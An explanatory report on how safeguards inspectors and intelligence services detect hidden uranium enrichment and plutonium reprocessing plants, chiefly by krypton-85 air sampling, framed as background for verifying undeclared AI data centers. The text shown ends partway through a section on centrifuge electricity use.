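# Finding Hidden Enrichment and Reprocessing Plants, and What It Means for Undeclared AI Data Centers

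## Background: the two kinds of plant and what it means to find one

A state that wants nuclear weapons must obtain fissile material, either plutonium or uranium with a high share of the isotope uranium-235. Enrichment plants supply the uranium, and reprocessing plants supply the plutonium. Both kinds of plant also serve civilian nuclear power, so owning one does not by itself prove that a state wants weapons. Most states have agreed to report their nuclear material and plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that the material stays in peaceful use. These checks are called safeguards, and on 30 June 2025 the IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force.

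An undeclared, or clandestine, plant is one that a state has not reported although its agreements require it to. The IAEA's safeguards glossary includes plants under construction and plants that have closed. Because the definition depends on a legal duty to report, it does not cover every secret plant. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains that non-members have no duty to accept safeguards on plants they develop themselves.

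Governments have looked for each other's secret plants since the 1940s. Their record also bears on the newer question of whether anyone could find an AI data center that a state had hidden in breach of an AI agreement.

### Why a bomb program needs one of the two

*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) calls producing fissile material the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon. For uranium, the difficulty is separating its isotopes, which are atoms of the same element that differ in weight. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, and only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases enough neutrons to split others. Fuel for ordinary power reactors contains 3 to 5% uranium-235. The IAEA classifies uranium above 20% as highly enriched uranium (HEU) and treats it as usable in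 a weapon without further enrichment, though an effective weapon needs a much higher share of uranium-235.

Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, so a state has to make it in a reactor and then extract it from the used fuel in a reprocessing plant. Uranium-233, which the IAEA also lists, is made from thorium in reactors and has to be extracted the same way. Unless a state steals what it needs or is given it by another state, it has to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel to get a first bomb.

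The search concentrates on the plants because the later steps are much easier to hide. The IAEA estimates that a state with HEU or plutonium in metal form, and with everything else ready, would need 7 to 10 days to turn it into finished weapon components. In MIT News's *Explained* (2018), Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, said the assembly work could happen in an office building or even a big kitchen. Finished material is also hard to detect in storage. The US National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) estimates that instruments can detect its radiation only from about 100 meters away or less, even without shielding.

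### How the two plants work

Enrichment starts with ore concentrate from a uranium mill, which a conversion plant turns into uranium hexafluoride (UF6). Operators feed the UF6 as a gas into centrifuges, which are hollow tubes that spin at very high speed. UF6 molecules that contain uranium-238 are slightly heavier than those with uranium-235, so they crowd a little more toward the wall. A circulating flow along the length of the tube multiplies this small difference, and operators draw off gas richer in uranium-235 at one end (the product) and poorer gas at the other (the tails).

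A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly. Wood and colleagues give a typical separation factor of 1.2 to 1.5, which means that the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the product is 1.2 to 1.5 times the ratio in the tails. Engineers therefore connect centrifuges into cascades, in series to reach a higher enrichment and in parallel to get more product. The older method, gaseous diffusion, had a separation factor of no more than 1.004, and its plants were enormous and used a lot of power. The National Academies thought it highly unlikely that a state would choose such a method for a secret plant unless it could not get centrifuges.

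Plutonium is made in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel captures neutrons and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239. The spent fuel then contains plutonium mixed with leftover uranium and fission products, the intensely radioactive fragments of split atoms. A reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium chemically. Unlike enrichment, this doesn't require separating isotopes, because plutonium and uranium are different elements. Dissolving the fuel also releases gases that had built up inside it, including krypton-85.

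This route needs a reactor as well as a reprocessing plant, and the reactor is harder to hide. The National Academies said a state might conceivably put a reprocessing plant underground, but judged hiding a production reactor practically impossible because it must release its heat somewhere. A state could instead take spent fuel from a reactor it has declared, a possibility the IAEA includes in its planning. Inspectors might then notice the missing fuel when they check the state's accounts.

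### Measuring a program: SQ and SWU

The IAEA plans its work around the significant quantity (SQ), the approximate amount of nuclear material for which it cannot exclude the possibility of a nuclear explosive. One SQ is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (HEU). These figures allow for unavoidable processing losses and are not critical masses. They are meant for a first bomb, and the National Academies noted that experienced weapon states could make more than one weapon from the same amount.

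For enrichment there is a second measure, the separative work unit (SWU), which expresses the effort needed to enrich uranium. Although the name suggests energy, the SWU does not measure it. Operators count it in kilograms and calculate it from the three flows of the plant:

ΔU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

Here P, W and F are the masses of product, tails (waste) and feed, and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. V is a "value function" that the physicist Paul Dirac derived. It is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture becomes purer in either direction, so the formula measures how much better sorted the uranium is after the process than before.

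In a National Academies example, a plant turns 1,000 kg of natural uranium into 4 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment and 996 kg of tails at 0.35%. By the formula, this takes roughly 730 SWU. One SQ is about 28 kg of such product, so it takes about 7 tonnes of natural uranium and 5,000 SWU. Analysts use this arithmetic constantly, because if they can estimate how many machines a hall contains and what each can do in a year, they can calculate how long a state would need to make enough HEU for a bomb.

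### Checking, confirming and searching

People who speak of "detecting" a nuclear program may mean any of three jobs.

When inspectors check a declared plant, they know its address, have its design information, and compare the operator's books with their own measurements. Cameras and seals cover the time between visits. If material goes missing, or if highly enriched uranium turns up where the state declared only low enrichment, inspectors have a good chance of noticing.

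Confirming a suspected plant differs from finding one because the location is already known and the question is what goes on inside. Inspectors who get in can wipe surfaces for dust and have a laboratory test it for enriched uranium or plutonium. The National Academies considered it highly likely that such sampling would reveal any significant enrichment or reprocessing at a suspect facility.

The National Academies were far less confident about searching a whole country for a plant at an unknown location. They thought networks of air samplers could reliably detect secret reprocessing over limited regions at reasonable cost, provided that the operators did not trap their krypton. They saw no reliable way to detect centrifuge enrichment over large areas at reasonable cost. Ten years earlier, the Office of Technology Assessment had called wide-area air monitoring very expensive and thought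 monitoring waterways was more practical. The 1999 IAEA study on which the National Academies relied reached the opposite view, ranking air monitoring above water monitoring.

A clean record at declared plants is therefore weak evidence that a state has no others. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all their nuclear material in peaceful use, and an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and wider access. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For 61, it could conclude only that the declared material did, because it had not finished evaluating whether the state had undeclared material or activities. The IAEA was not accusing those 61 states of hiding anything, since this evaluation takes longer than verifying declared material.

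Before 1991 the IAEA checked the material states declared and assumed national intelligence services would uncover covert plants. After the discovery of Iraq's secret program that year, the agency began a reform called Programme 93+2, which aimed to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. The reform led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997.

### The terms of detection

A *signature* is a physical or human trace of an activity that an outsider can observe. The obvious signature of plutonium production is waste heat. The National Academies estimate that a reactor making ten SQs a year has a thermal power of about 250 megawatts, as much heat as a small city gives off.

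For substances that leak out, the strength of the signature depends on the *source term*, the amount a plant releases in a given time. The 1999 study estimated that a centrifuge plant making 25 kg of HEU a year has a source term between 0.01 and 1 gram of HEU a year.

The *background* is the level of a trace that is present whether or not a hidden plant exists. Plutonium from the atmospheric bomb tests of the 1950s and early 1960s still turns up in environmental samples, so a speck of plutonium in soil may not have come from a secret reprocessing plant.

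Two probabilities describe how good a method is. *Detection probability* is the chance that the method picks up an activity that is there. When IAEA inspectors choose how many items to measure in a store, for example, they commonly aim for 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on how thorough the check has to be. *False alarm probability* is the chance that the method detects something that is not there, such as a statistical finding that material is missing when nobody has taken any. The IAEA generally sets the probability of a false finding of missing material at a small value, such as 1%.

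Finally, a *cue* is information that leads inspectors or analysts to a particular place. Kemp described one that does not yet exist in practice, in which a cheap sensor would pick up dust from escaped UF6 and analysts would use weather data to trace it to a few buildings or city blocks.

Cues matter because they make a positive test result more reliable, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a test has a 90% chance of detecting a hidden plant and a 1% chance of a false alarm. If a suspected building has even odds of containing a plant, a positive result raises the probability to about 99%. If the same test is used on 10,000 industrial buildings, exactly one of which contains a plant, it will flag about 100 buildings without a plant and usually the one with it, so any given positive has less than a 1% chance of being right. If a cue first cuts the list to 20 buildings, including the one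 with the plant, a positive is right more than four times in five. A second, independent test would also clear most of the 100 or so flagged buildings, but if it requires indoor samples, inspectors would need access to them.

### Who looks, and what they can see

Only the IAEA routinely sees declared plants from the inside. In 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, collected nearly 1,000 samples, ran nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. It also reads trade statistics, scientific papers and the press, and accepts information that states volunteer about one another. It has no spy satellites or informants of its own, and its access to sites a state has not declared depends on the agreements in force and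 the state's cooperation.

National intelligence services can photograph a site in visible and infrared light, intercept communications and recruit people without the other state's consent, but they usually have no legal right to enter the site. The technical methods are known as national technical means. Human sources may be the most productive. The National Academies estimated that a completely secret program, even in an experienced state, would need at least several hundred workers, and that one defector could be enough to expose it. Kemp argued in 2018 that the most powerful insights into Iran's program had come from traditional intelligence, not from IAEA inspections, though he added that such intelligence can be unreliable in closed societies like North Korea. Intelligence services may also hesitate to publish what they know for fear of exposing how they learned it.

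Independent analysts at universities and research institutes work from open sources: commercial satellite images, customs records, technical literature and news reports. They have no inspectors or intercepts, and they seldom find the first clue to an unknown site. But once somebody has named a place, they can examine it closely and publish what they find. Commercial images are also useful to governments because they can be shared openly. The National Academies expected that a state with a secret tip could use them to show others where the suspect site is and request an inspection without revealing its source.

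## Krypton-85: detecting reprocessing from the air

Satellite images are less useful for finding reprocessing plants than for finding reactors, which can be detected by their waste heat. Thick shielding walls can reveal a reprocessing plant during construction, but a finished one may look like any other industrial building. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar in 2007, and eleven years later nobody had publicly identified a plant that could have separated its plutonium.

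Reprocessing releases the radioactive gas krypton-85 into the air. Schoeppner (2018) concluded that the gas works well for monitoring a plant at a known location, but much less well for finding one at an unknown location. He wrote the study, *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing*, for the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of nuclear experts.

### Why the gas escapes

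Krypton-85 is a fission product, and the metal tubes around reactor fuel hold it in. According to Roß's 2010 University of Hamburg dissertation, *Simulation of atmospheric krypton-85 transport*, less than 1% escapes while the fuel is intact. Another 2 to 6% comes out when the plant opens and chops the rods, and the remaining 94 to 98% when acid dissolves them. Some plants dissolve fuel in molten salt instead, but Schoeppner expects the choice of method to make little difference to the krypton-85 released.

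The amount of krypton-85 released depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor and how long it has cooled. Scientists measure it in becquerels (Bq), or radioactive decays per second. A terabecquerel (TBq) is a trillion becquerels. Schoeppner assumes that separating one SQ of plutonium (8 kg) releases at least 128 TBq. That corresponds to lightly used fuel from a plutonium production reactor after a year of cooling, or to ordinary power reactor fuel after about ten years. A release of 128 TBq weighs less than 10 grams.

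Krypton is a noble gas, so it hardly reacts with anything. Filters that trap other radioactive substances let it through, and rain does not wash it out of the air. Only radioactive decay removes krypton-85, with a half-life of 10.8 years. Other substances in the fuel are more radioactive, but almost none of them gets past the filters. The table gives figures from the 1999 IAEA study, as reproduced by Schoeppner, for fuel that contains one SQ of weapon-grade plutonium.

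| Substance | Activity in the fuel | Share that reaches the air | Activity that reaches the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krypton-85 | 110 TBq | 100% | 110 TBq |
| Tritium | 4.3 TBq | 30% | 1.3 TBq |
| Plutonium-239 | 17 TBq | 0.000009% | 0.0000016 TBq |
| Cesium-137 | 1,000 TBq | 0.0000003% | 0.000003 TBq |
| Iodine-129 | 0.000013 TBq | 8% | 0.000001 TBq |

Cesium-137 has about nine times the activity of krypton-85 inside the fuel, but outside the plant there is tens of millions of times more krypton-85. Iodine-131 was an early candidate for monitoring, but its half-life is only eight days, filters can hold it back, and rain removes much of the rest. Radioactive xenon is a noble gas and escapes as easily as krypton, but the useful isotopes have half-lives of days, so they decay before anyone opens the fuel. Tritium is the next best candidate after krypton-85, but about 70% of it leaves in the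 plant's water, and Schoeppner puts the detection range for the airborne part at about 10 km, even for plants that process more than 15 SQ a year.

An operator could in principle capture the krypton before it reaches the stack. Engineers in the United States and Japan have experimented with this at reprocessing plants, and several methods have caught 99% or more in tests. No plant is known to do it routinely. The equipment is expensive and hazardous to run, and regulators do not require it because the radiation dose to people downwind is low. Schoeppner argues that any capture system at a hidden plant would be a prototype, likely to slow the work and prone to accidental releases. That seems right for a first attempt, but the argument rests on the lack of industrial experience, not on a physical obstacle. All the detection figures below assume that the hidden plant releases its krypton.

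### How laboratories measure it

Krypton makes up about one millionth of the air, and nearly all of it is stable. In 2010 a cubic meter of air in the Northern Hemisphere contained 1.36 Bq of krypton-85, according to Schoeppner, in *Detecting Clandestine Reprocessing Activities in the Middle East* (2018). The Southern Hemisphere had 1.30 Bq. The north has more because nearly all reprocessing has taken place there and air crosses the equator slowly.

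Germany's Federal Office for Radiation Protection has measured krypton-85 since 1973, at up to 26 sites in Germany and abroad. It usually collects about 10 cubic meters of air over a week for each sample. The laboratory removes the water vapor and carbon dioxide, then pumps the rest through charcoal cooled with liquid nitrogen. The cold charcoal traps the krypton and releases it when warmed. A counter then records the electrons that krypton-85 emits as it decays. The result has a systematic uncertainty of about 3%.

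Newer instruments count krypton-85 atoms without waiting for them to decay. They use lasers, tuned to a frequency that only krypton-85 absorbs, to slow the atoms and hold them in a magnetic trap, where the atoms glow and a detector counts them. This is a large gain because 3 liters of Northern Hemisphere air contain roughly two million krypton-85 atoms, and only about 15 of them decay in an hour. *Online monitoring of atmospheric krypton-85 with hourly time resolution* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated system that needs 3 liters of air and an hour and a half per measurement.

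This makes sampling cheaper, since a drone could carry bottles of that size. It helps less with the main difficulty, telling a hidden plant's krypton apart from that of other sources. A 3% uncertainty on a background of 1.36 Bq per cubic meter is about 0.04 Bq, so a plume has to add roughly 0.08 Bq per cubic meter to stand out. The background varies by more than that downwind of a large civilian plant.

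### The Cold War flights

Air sampling for nuclear intelligence began near the end of the Second World War, when the United States sent planes over Germany to collect air and test it for xenon. After the war, American and British intelligence services wanted to know whether the Soviet Union was making plutonium, and later how much. To learn what a plutonium plant's releases looked like from a distance, the Americans ran trials in 1949 at Hanford, their own plutonium site in Washington state. Operators there released large quantities of radioactive material in Operation Green Run, which emitted chiefly iodine-131, and in Operation Bluenose, which concerned krypton-85.

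Krypton turned out to be the better tracer, and the British began collecting it over Soviet territory. The flights, first called Operation Nomination and later Music Programme, used Canberra bombers that were based in Australia, according to Schoeppner. A compressor in the bomb bay, driven by air from the engines, pumped outside air into pressure bottles, usually above 6 km. The crews brought the bottles back to Britain for analysis.

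The altitude kept the planes out of reach of Soviet defenses and reduced the influence of any single plant on the samples. Near the ground, a fresh plume from one plant can swamp everything else in a sample. Air takes about a week to mix up to 6 km, and by then the krypton from many releases has blended together. High-altitude samples are therefore useful for estimating how much plutonium a country has separated in total, but they give little information about where a plant is.

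The Music Programme ended in 1958, when the two governments concluded that the Soviet Union had enough weapons for virtually any war plan. The Royal Air Force and American U-2 planes flew similar missions well into the 1960s, and the United States set up samplers at its consulates and other buildings abroad.

In 1986 Frank von Hippel, David Albright and Barbara Levi, independent scientists in the United States, estimated the whole Soviet plutonium stockpile without any flights. They calculated the total krypton-85 in the atmosphere from published measurements of its average concentration in the Northern Hemisphere, corrected for radioactive decay, and subtracted what American plants had released. Nearly all the remainder had to be Soviet, because other countries had reprocessed little. They divided the Soviet share by the amount of krypton-85 released per kilogram of plutonium to get the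 stockpile.

This method could not find a small program today, because the errors in emissions figures are many times larger than the krypton-85 released from one SQ, about one bomb's worth. Roß estimates that the atmosphere held about 5.4 million TBq of krypton-85 in 2005, and the release from one SQ is roughly 0.002% of that. The plants that publish their emissions claim an accuracy of about 3%, and estimates for the others are uncertain by 10 to 20% or more.

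Local sampling was still useful. In the mid- to late 1990s, Russian intelligence installed CIA equipment in the Russian embassy in Pyongyang to find out whether North Korea was separating plutonium at Yongbyon. Neither government has described the equipment, but outside analysts assume it measured krypton-85.

### What instruments picked up near real plants

The best field test took place around a small German reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe. Between 1985 and 1988, researchers collected weekly air samples at several distances from the plant and compared them with its operating record. The plant's fuel released about 28 TBq of krypton-85 per kilogram of plutonium, roughly twice what fuel containing weapon-grade plutonium would release. The researchers therefore counted 4 kg of the plant's plutonium as 8 kg, or one SQ, of weapon-grade plutonium.

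| Distance from the plant | Chance of detecting 1 SQ a week with a weekly sample | Smallest rate that a sample could have detected |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 km | 80–90% | 2 g a week |
| 5 km | 70% | 40 g a week |
| 39 km | 40% | 200 g a week |
| 130 km | 15% | 1,000 g a week |

The right-hand column gives the smallest rate that monitors could have detected in favorable weather, not one they could count on detecting. At 130 km, they had only a 15% chance of detecting a plant running at eight times the minimum rate.

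A low chance of detection per sample matters less if the plant keeps running. If the weekly results were independent, a 15% chance of detection each week would grow to about 80% over ten weeks. But a plant at that speed would have separated ten SQs by then, so the detection would come too late to prevent a first bomb.

The researchers reported a false alarm rate below 3.5% at distances up to 40 km. Roß, describing the same measurements, gives 2.1% at 5 km and 9.9% at 40 km. At one station with weekly samples, a 3.5% rate would mean about two false alarms a year, and a 9.9% rate about five.

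The other long series comes from Tsukuba, Japan, about 60 km from a reprocessing plant at Tokai. Kemp and Schlosser (2008), in *A performance estimate for the detection of undeclared nuclear-fuel reprocessing*, set a stricter threshold, counting a sample as a detection only if it exceeded the background by 0.14 Bq per cubic meter. This should produce a false alarm in 0.05% of samples. With that threshold, the chance of detecting continuous separation of weapon-grade plutonium was 10% at 100 g a day, 50% at 300 g a day, and 80% at 900 g a day.

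Schoeppner gives a minimum detectable rate of 6,300 g a week at 60 km from Tokai, against 1,000 g a week at 130 km from Karlsruhe. He attributes the difference to local winds, but much of it seems to come from defining the minimum differently for each site. The Tokai figure is 900 g a day, the rate with an 80% chance of detection, while the Karlsruhe figures are the smallest rates that could have been detected at all. The comparable figure for Tokai is 45 g a day, or about 315 g a week, which had a 0.6% chance of detection. That falls between the Karlsruhe results for 39 km and 130 km, as one would expect from the distance.

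Kemp and Schlosser found that weather was the main influence on the detection rate, so neither site's percentages apply to a plant in another valley or climate.

### Watching a known plant: Dimona and Yongbyon

If the plant's location is known, monitors can at least choose where to sample the air. Schoeppner simulated krypton plumes from Dimona, the Israeli nuclear site in the Negev desert, where analysts believe there is an underground reprocessing plant. Israel does not acknowledge the plant, and the site is not under international safeguards. Schoeppner assumed that the plant separates 18 kg of plutonium a year and releases krypton at a steady rate. Using weather records for 2010, he followed each day's plume for seven days.

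A single station in southwestern Jordan would have detected the plant on about 10% of days. Two or three stations in the most common wind directions would give nearly constant coverage. The best place for one is inside Israel, a few kilometers to a few tens of kilometers south of the site. Real plants process fuel in campaigns, so their plumes would be stronger and easier to detect on the days they run.

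Reprocessing at Yongbyon, in North Korea, is harder to detect from abroad. The reactor there makes about one SQ of plutonium a year, and the reprocessing plant can process a full load of its fuel in four to six months. Schoeppner found that the local terrain and winds keep most of the krypton close to the plant. If the plant separated one SQ every two months, the krypton would be detectable in Pyongyang, about 100 km away, on about 15% of the days when the plant was emitting, or roughly nine days in a two-month campaign. A sampler in an embassy there would therefore have a good chance of detecting it. Outside the country, the krypton would be detectable only at a rate of about one SQ a week, and there is no prevailing wind to help decide where to put a station.

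These results matter most for treaties. If a state agrees to stop reprocessing at a plant, inspectors could use a few nearby stations to check that it has stopped, without going inside. They could not use the same stations to tell whether an operating plant was separating more plutonium than it declared, because wind and release patterns vary so much that the amount of krypton in a sample is a poor guide to the amount of plutonium.

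### Searching without an address

The IAEA studied wide-area environmental sampling, which means taking air, water or soil samples across a whole region, as a way to find plants at unknown locations. The 1999 study, STR-321, took three years and involved six member states. It considered krypton-85 alongside strontium-90, iodine-129 and two forms of cesium. Soil held too little of any of them, and results from water depended too much on local geography and on how a plant discharged its waste. Air sampling was the most promising, but the study concluded that a permanent worldwide grid of stations would cost too much.

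The Model Additional Protocol allows this kind of sampling in principle, but the IAEA's Board of Governors has to approve it first. At a 2005 meeting, the agency's technical advisers recommended against pursuing long-range detection of noble gases, citing high costs and a "low probability of definitive detection."

A fixed krypton network would be expensive because it would need many more stations than the network that monitors nuclear tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty relies partly on stations that measure radioactive xenon. Xenon decays quickly, so its background is low and stations can detect a test from thousands of kilometers away. Forty stations are enough for the whole world. Krypton from a small reprocessing plant, however, fades into the background within a few hundred kilometers. Schoeppner shows a hypothetical European network with stations every 300 km. At that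 spacing, covering the world's land area would take more than 1,600 stations, and test-ban stations cost $1–2 million each to build. Station locations are also public or easy to learn, so a plant operator could plan around them.

His alternative is to collect air at random places. Suppose that a plant's plume is detectable over a *footprint* of area f, somewhere inside a search area A. One random sample has a chance f/A of landing in the footprint, and N samples all miss it with probability (1 − f/A) to the power N. To detect the plant with probability P, inspectors therefore need

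N = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f/A).

Inspectors can spread the N samples over the time the plant takes to separate one SQ, because Schoeppner's goal is to detect it within that time. A plant making one SQ a month has an average footprint of about 23,000 km². In a search area of 10 million km², roughly the size of China or the United States, f/A is 0.0023. A 90% chance of detection then requires about 1,000 samples, or 33 a day for 30 days.

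Schoeppner's own figure for this case is about 50 samples a day, and two of his endnotes point to the reason for the gap. The footprints are averages over hypothetical plants in both hemispheres, including southern sites where little other krypton interferes. The figure of 50 is meant to represent the Northern Hemisphere, where plumes fade into the background sooner. Working backward, 50 samples a day corresponds to a footprint of about 15,000 km², two-thirds of the average. That is well within the range of his simulations for the Middle East, where footprints varied from half to twice the average, depending on the location.

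| Rate of separation | Average footprint today | Samples needed | Samples a day, from the formula | Samples a day, Schoeppner's estimate | Samples a day, from the formula, 30 years after all reprocessing ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 SQ a week | 120,000 km² | 190 | 27 | about 50 | 2.6 |
| 1 SQ a month | 23,000 km² | 1,000 | 33 | about 50 | 2.8 |
| 1 SQ a year | 850 km² | 27,000 | 74 | up to 150 | 3.5 |

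A slower plant has a smaller plume, but it also gives inspectors more time. If there were no background, the two effects would roughly cancel, and finding any plant would take about the same number of samples a day. But the background makes slower plants harder to find, because a weak plume can be detected only close to the plant. With 50 samples a day, the chance of finding a plant that makes one SQ a year falls to about 50%. It would be easier to find if it released its krypton in weekly bursts, which would double its footprint.

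The sample numbers do not account for false alarms. In the Middle East simulations, Schoeppner counted a sample as elevated if it exceeded the background by two standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of clean samples would exceed that threshold by chance, so 50 samples a day would produce about one false alarm a day. The real number could be higher because krypton concentrations have more very high values than a bell curve would predict, as Schoeppner, Glaser and Walker (2015) pointed out in *Detecting clandestine plutonium separation activities with krypton-85*. Kemp and Schlosser's stricter threshold would cut false alarms to about one every 40 days, but it would also shrink the footprint, so inspectors would need more samples.

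Schoeppner suggests following up a suspicious reading with another sample at the same place the next day, then with satellite images, helicopter flights or inspections on the ground. The plume may have moved by the next day, so a normal second reading would be only weak evidence against reprocessing. Analysts could also use wind records to trace the air back toward its source.

Air sampling looks manageable for one region but daunting for the whole world. For ten Middle Eastern countries with past, present or planned nuclear programs, Schoeppner divides the area among three airports, with aircraft from each collecting about 17 samples a day. The aircraft would have to descend below about 1 to 2 km for every sample, because fresh plumes stay near the ground. Cold War crews could fly at high altitude without permission, but daily low flights over ten countries would need the consent of all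 ten. A conventional counter handles two to six samples a day, so the laboratories would need 8 to 25 counters, or about four atom-trap instruments as fast as the one Chu and colleagues built.

Fifty samples a day is more than 18,000 a year for a single region, while the IAEA collected nearly 1,000 samples of all kinds worldwide in 2025. Covering all the world's land at the same density would take about 750 samples a day, and the method would hardly work in Europe, where La Hague and other declared plants would mask a hidden one. Schoeppner and Glaser (2016), in *Present and future potential of krypton-85*, concluded that with today's background only plants separating at least one SQ a week could be detected with feasible effort. The later work is more hopeful mainly because it considers one region at a time.

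The number of air samples needed is proportional to the search area, so inspectors need far fewer if they leave out deserts and mountains without roads or power. Accepting a 50% chance of detection instead of 90% cuts the number to about a third. Information that points to a suspected region reduces it the most. Roß simulated sampling close to the center of a plume from such a region and found that a release of 3.2 TBq, which corresponds to about 200 g of plutonium, would in most cases remain detectable for 24 hours. Inspectors could also take air samples when they visit declared nuclear sites, though Roß notes that these visits are infrequent and always go to the same places.

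### Would ending civilian reprocessing help?

Most of the background krypton-85 that can mask a secret plant's emissions comes from legal reprocessing plants. In 2010, the French plant at La Hague released about 226,000 TBq, or nearly five SQs' worth of krypton per day. Schoeppner and colleagues estimated in 2015 that recent emissions from known plants regularly raise krypton levels at least 10% above the baseline on 40% of the world's land. When they simulated a secret plant in central France, its effect was too small to see on the krypton map.

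Schoeppner therefore argues that states should end civilian reprocessing. He considers it uneconomic and unnecessary for nuclear power, and thinks a future treaty banning the production of plutonium for weapons would be easier to verify if it banned all reprocessing. If reprocessing ended, the daily swings in krypton-85 downwind of the big plants would stop within days, cutting the number of samples inspectors need by about 20% on average. The baseline would then decay, so they would need 60% fewer samples than today after 10 years and 90% fewer after 30. In his Middle East study, the number of samples for the ten countries falls from about 50 a day to 20 and then to 5.

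The improvement is so large because small additions are easier to detect against a lower baseline. Thirty years into a ban, about a seventh of today's krypton-85 would be left, and the measurement error, which is a percentage of the total, would shrink in proportion. The footprint of a plant making one SQ a month would grow from 23,000 to 275,000 km². A ban would also make high readings easier to interpret, since no legal plant could explain them.

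However, a state that wanted a secret plant could use the thirty-year wait for a verification system, and the ban would have to come into force while it was still hard to check. The early gain would be largest where daily swings are the main problem, such as in Europe, and negligible in the Southern Hemisphere, which has no fresh plumes.

The states that reprocess also show little sign of stopping, except for Britain, which closed one of its two plants at Sellafield in 2018 and the other in 2022. In *On est né avec le nucléaire*, Gousseau (2026) reported from the La Hague area in October 2026 that the French operator, Orano, was preparing a huge new project to recycle used fuel, despite local opposition. In 2018, Russia had one plant operating at Mayak and another starting up at Zheleznogorsk, where it also planned a larger one. China had a pilot plant at Jiuquan.

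Japan has spent decades trying to open a large plant at Rokkasho. Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) counted 27 postponements, and the prefecture's governor said that the current deadline of March 2027 would slip too. The operator's plan, described in IPFM's *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), is to reprocess the first 70 tonnes of fuel between October 2027 and March 2028 and reach 400 tonnes a year in fiscal year 2030. Japan persists partly because its reactor pools are filling up. Rokkasho's own storage pool is also almost full, according to IPFM's *Japan's never ending reprocessing saga* (2023). Roß lists a release of 46,000 TBq from Rokkasho in 2007, about as much as Sellafield released in 2010, so opening Rokkasho could cancel out the drop in krypton-85 emissions from Britain's closures.

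Capturing krypton at declared plants could make hidden plants easier or harder to detect. If La Hague and the other declared plants trapped their krypton, the background would fall just as it would under a reprocessing ban, and states could keep reprocessing. Schoeppner and colleagues proposed this in 2015 and conceded that it would add to the cost of an already uneconomic industry. But if declared plants turned capture from a prototype into a routine technology, a hidden plant could adopt it too, and a clean background would not help much in detecting a plant that released almost nothing.

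A cheaper proposal is for operators to declare their stack emissions every day, so that analysts could calculate the expected krypton at any place and subtract it. Schoeppner expects this to reduce the number of samples by only about 10%, and he notes that operators have little incentive to publish the data. Declarations would at least remove some guesswork about emissions. The 2015 paper by Schoeppner and his colleagues put Mayak's yearly release at about 49,000 TBq, while his Middle East study used 14,000 TBq.

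German researchers are now testing how much of the krypton-85 from known plants they can subtract from measurements. At a conference in September 2025, Brander, Ross and colleagues presented *20 years of Krypton-85 measurements revisited*, which covers weekly measurements from 2005 to 2024. They found that the baseline fell until 2011, rose until 2017 and has fallen since, in step with emissions from La Hague and Sellafield, although it had looked steady since about 2005. Using detailed emission data from Orano for 2006 to 2013, they calculated how much krypton from La Hague each station should have received.

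Ross and Brander (2025), in *Assessment of emissions from noble gas background sources*, described tracing more than 10,000 weekly samples back along the winds to see whether they could attribute the krypton to particular plants. The closure of Sellafield gives them a natural test, since a known source disappeared while a larger one nearby kept running. The September presentation left open whether the method could pick out a new, unknown plant.

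## Why centrifuge halls are hard to see from outside

Enrichment does not split atoms, so it makes no fission products, and a centrifuge plant releases nothing comparable to krypton-85. The plant also gives off little heat. The National Academies estimated in 2005 that a centrifuge plant making ten SQs of HEU a year would use about 300 kilowatts (kW) of electricity, about 1/800 of the 250 megawatts (MW) of heat from a reactor making ten SQs of plutonium.

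Centrifuge halls are much less conspicuous than gaseous diffusion plants. Critics of nuclear power once argued that enrichment would be difficult to hide, and that governments could therefore discourage it. They were right about diffusion plants, but a 2004 report by Victor Gilinsky, Marvin Miller and Harmon Hubbard, published by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, substantially qualified their view.

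### Electricity

An electric motor spins each centrifuge. Once the rotor is up to speed, the motor only has to make up for friction, which is low because the rotor spins in a vacuum. Engineers state a plant's electricity use in kilowatt-hours (kWh) per SWU. Multiplying this by the SWU that the plant performs in a year, and dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year, gives its average power in kilowatts:

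average power = SWU per year × kWh per SWU ÷ 8,760

A centrifuge plant that makes enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon a year would draw about 54 kW on average, roughly what 45 American homes use. A gaseous diffusion plant with the same output would draw about 1.3 MW. One weapon takes 25 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment, and Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, calculated that producing it takes about 4,700 SWU if the tails contain 0.32% uranium-235. Each SWU takes about 100 kWh with centrifuges and 2,500 kWh with diffusion, according to a 1978 *Scientific American* article by Donald Olander, cited in Habib (2007), *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*. The average draw is the number of SWU times the energy per SWU, divided by the 8,760 hours in a year.

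| Basis of the estimate | kWh per SWU | Average power for 4,700 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|
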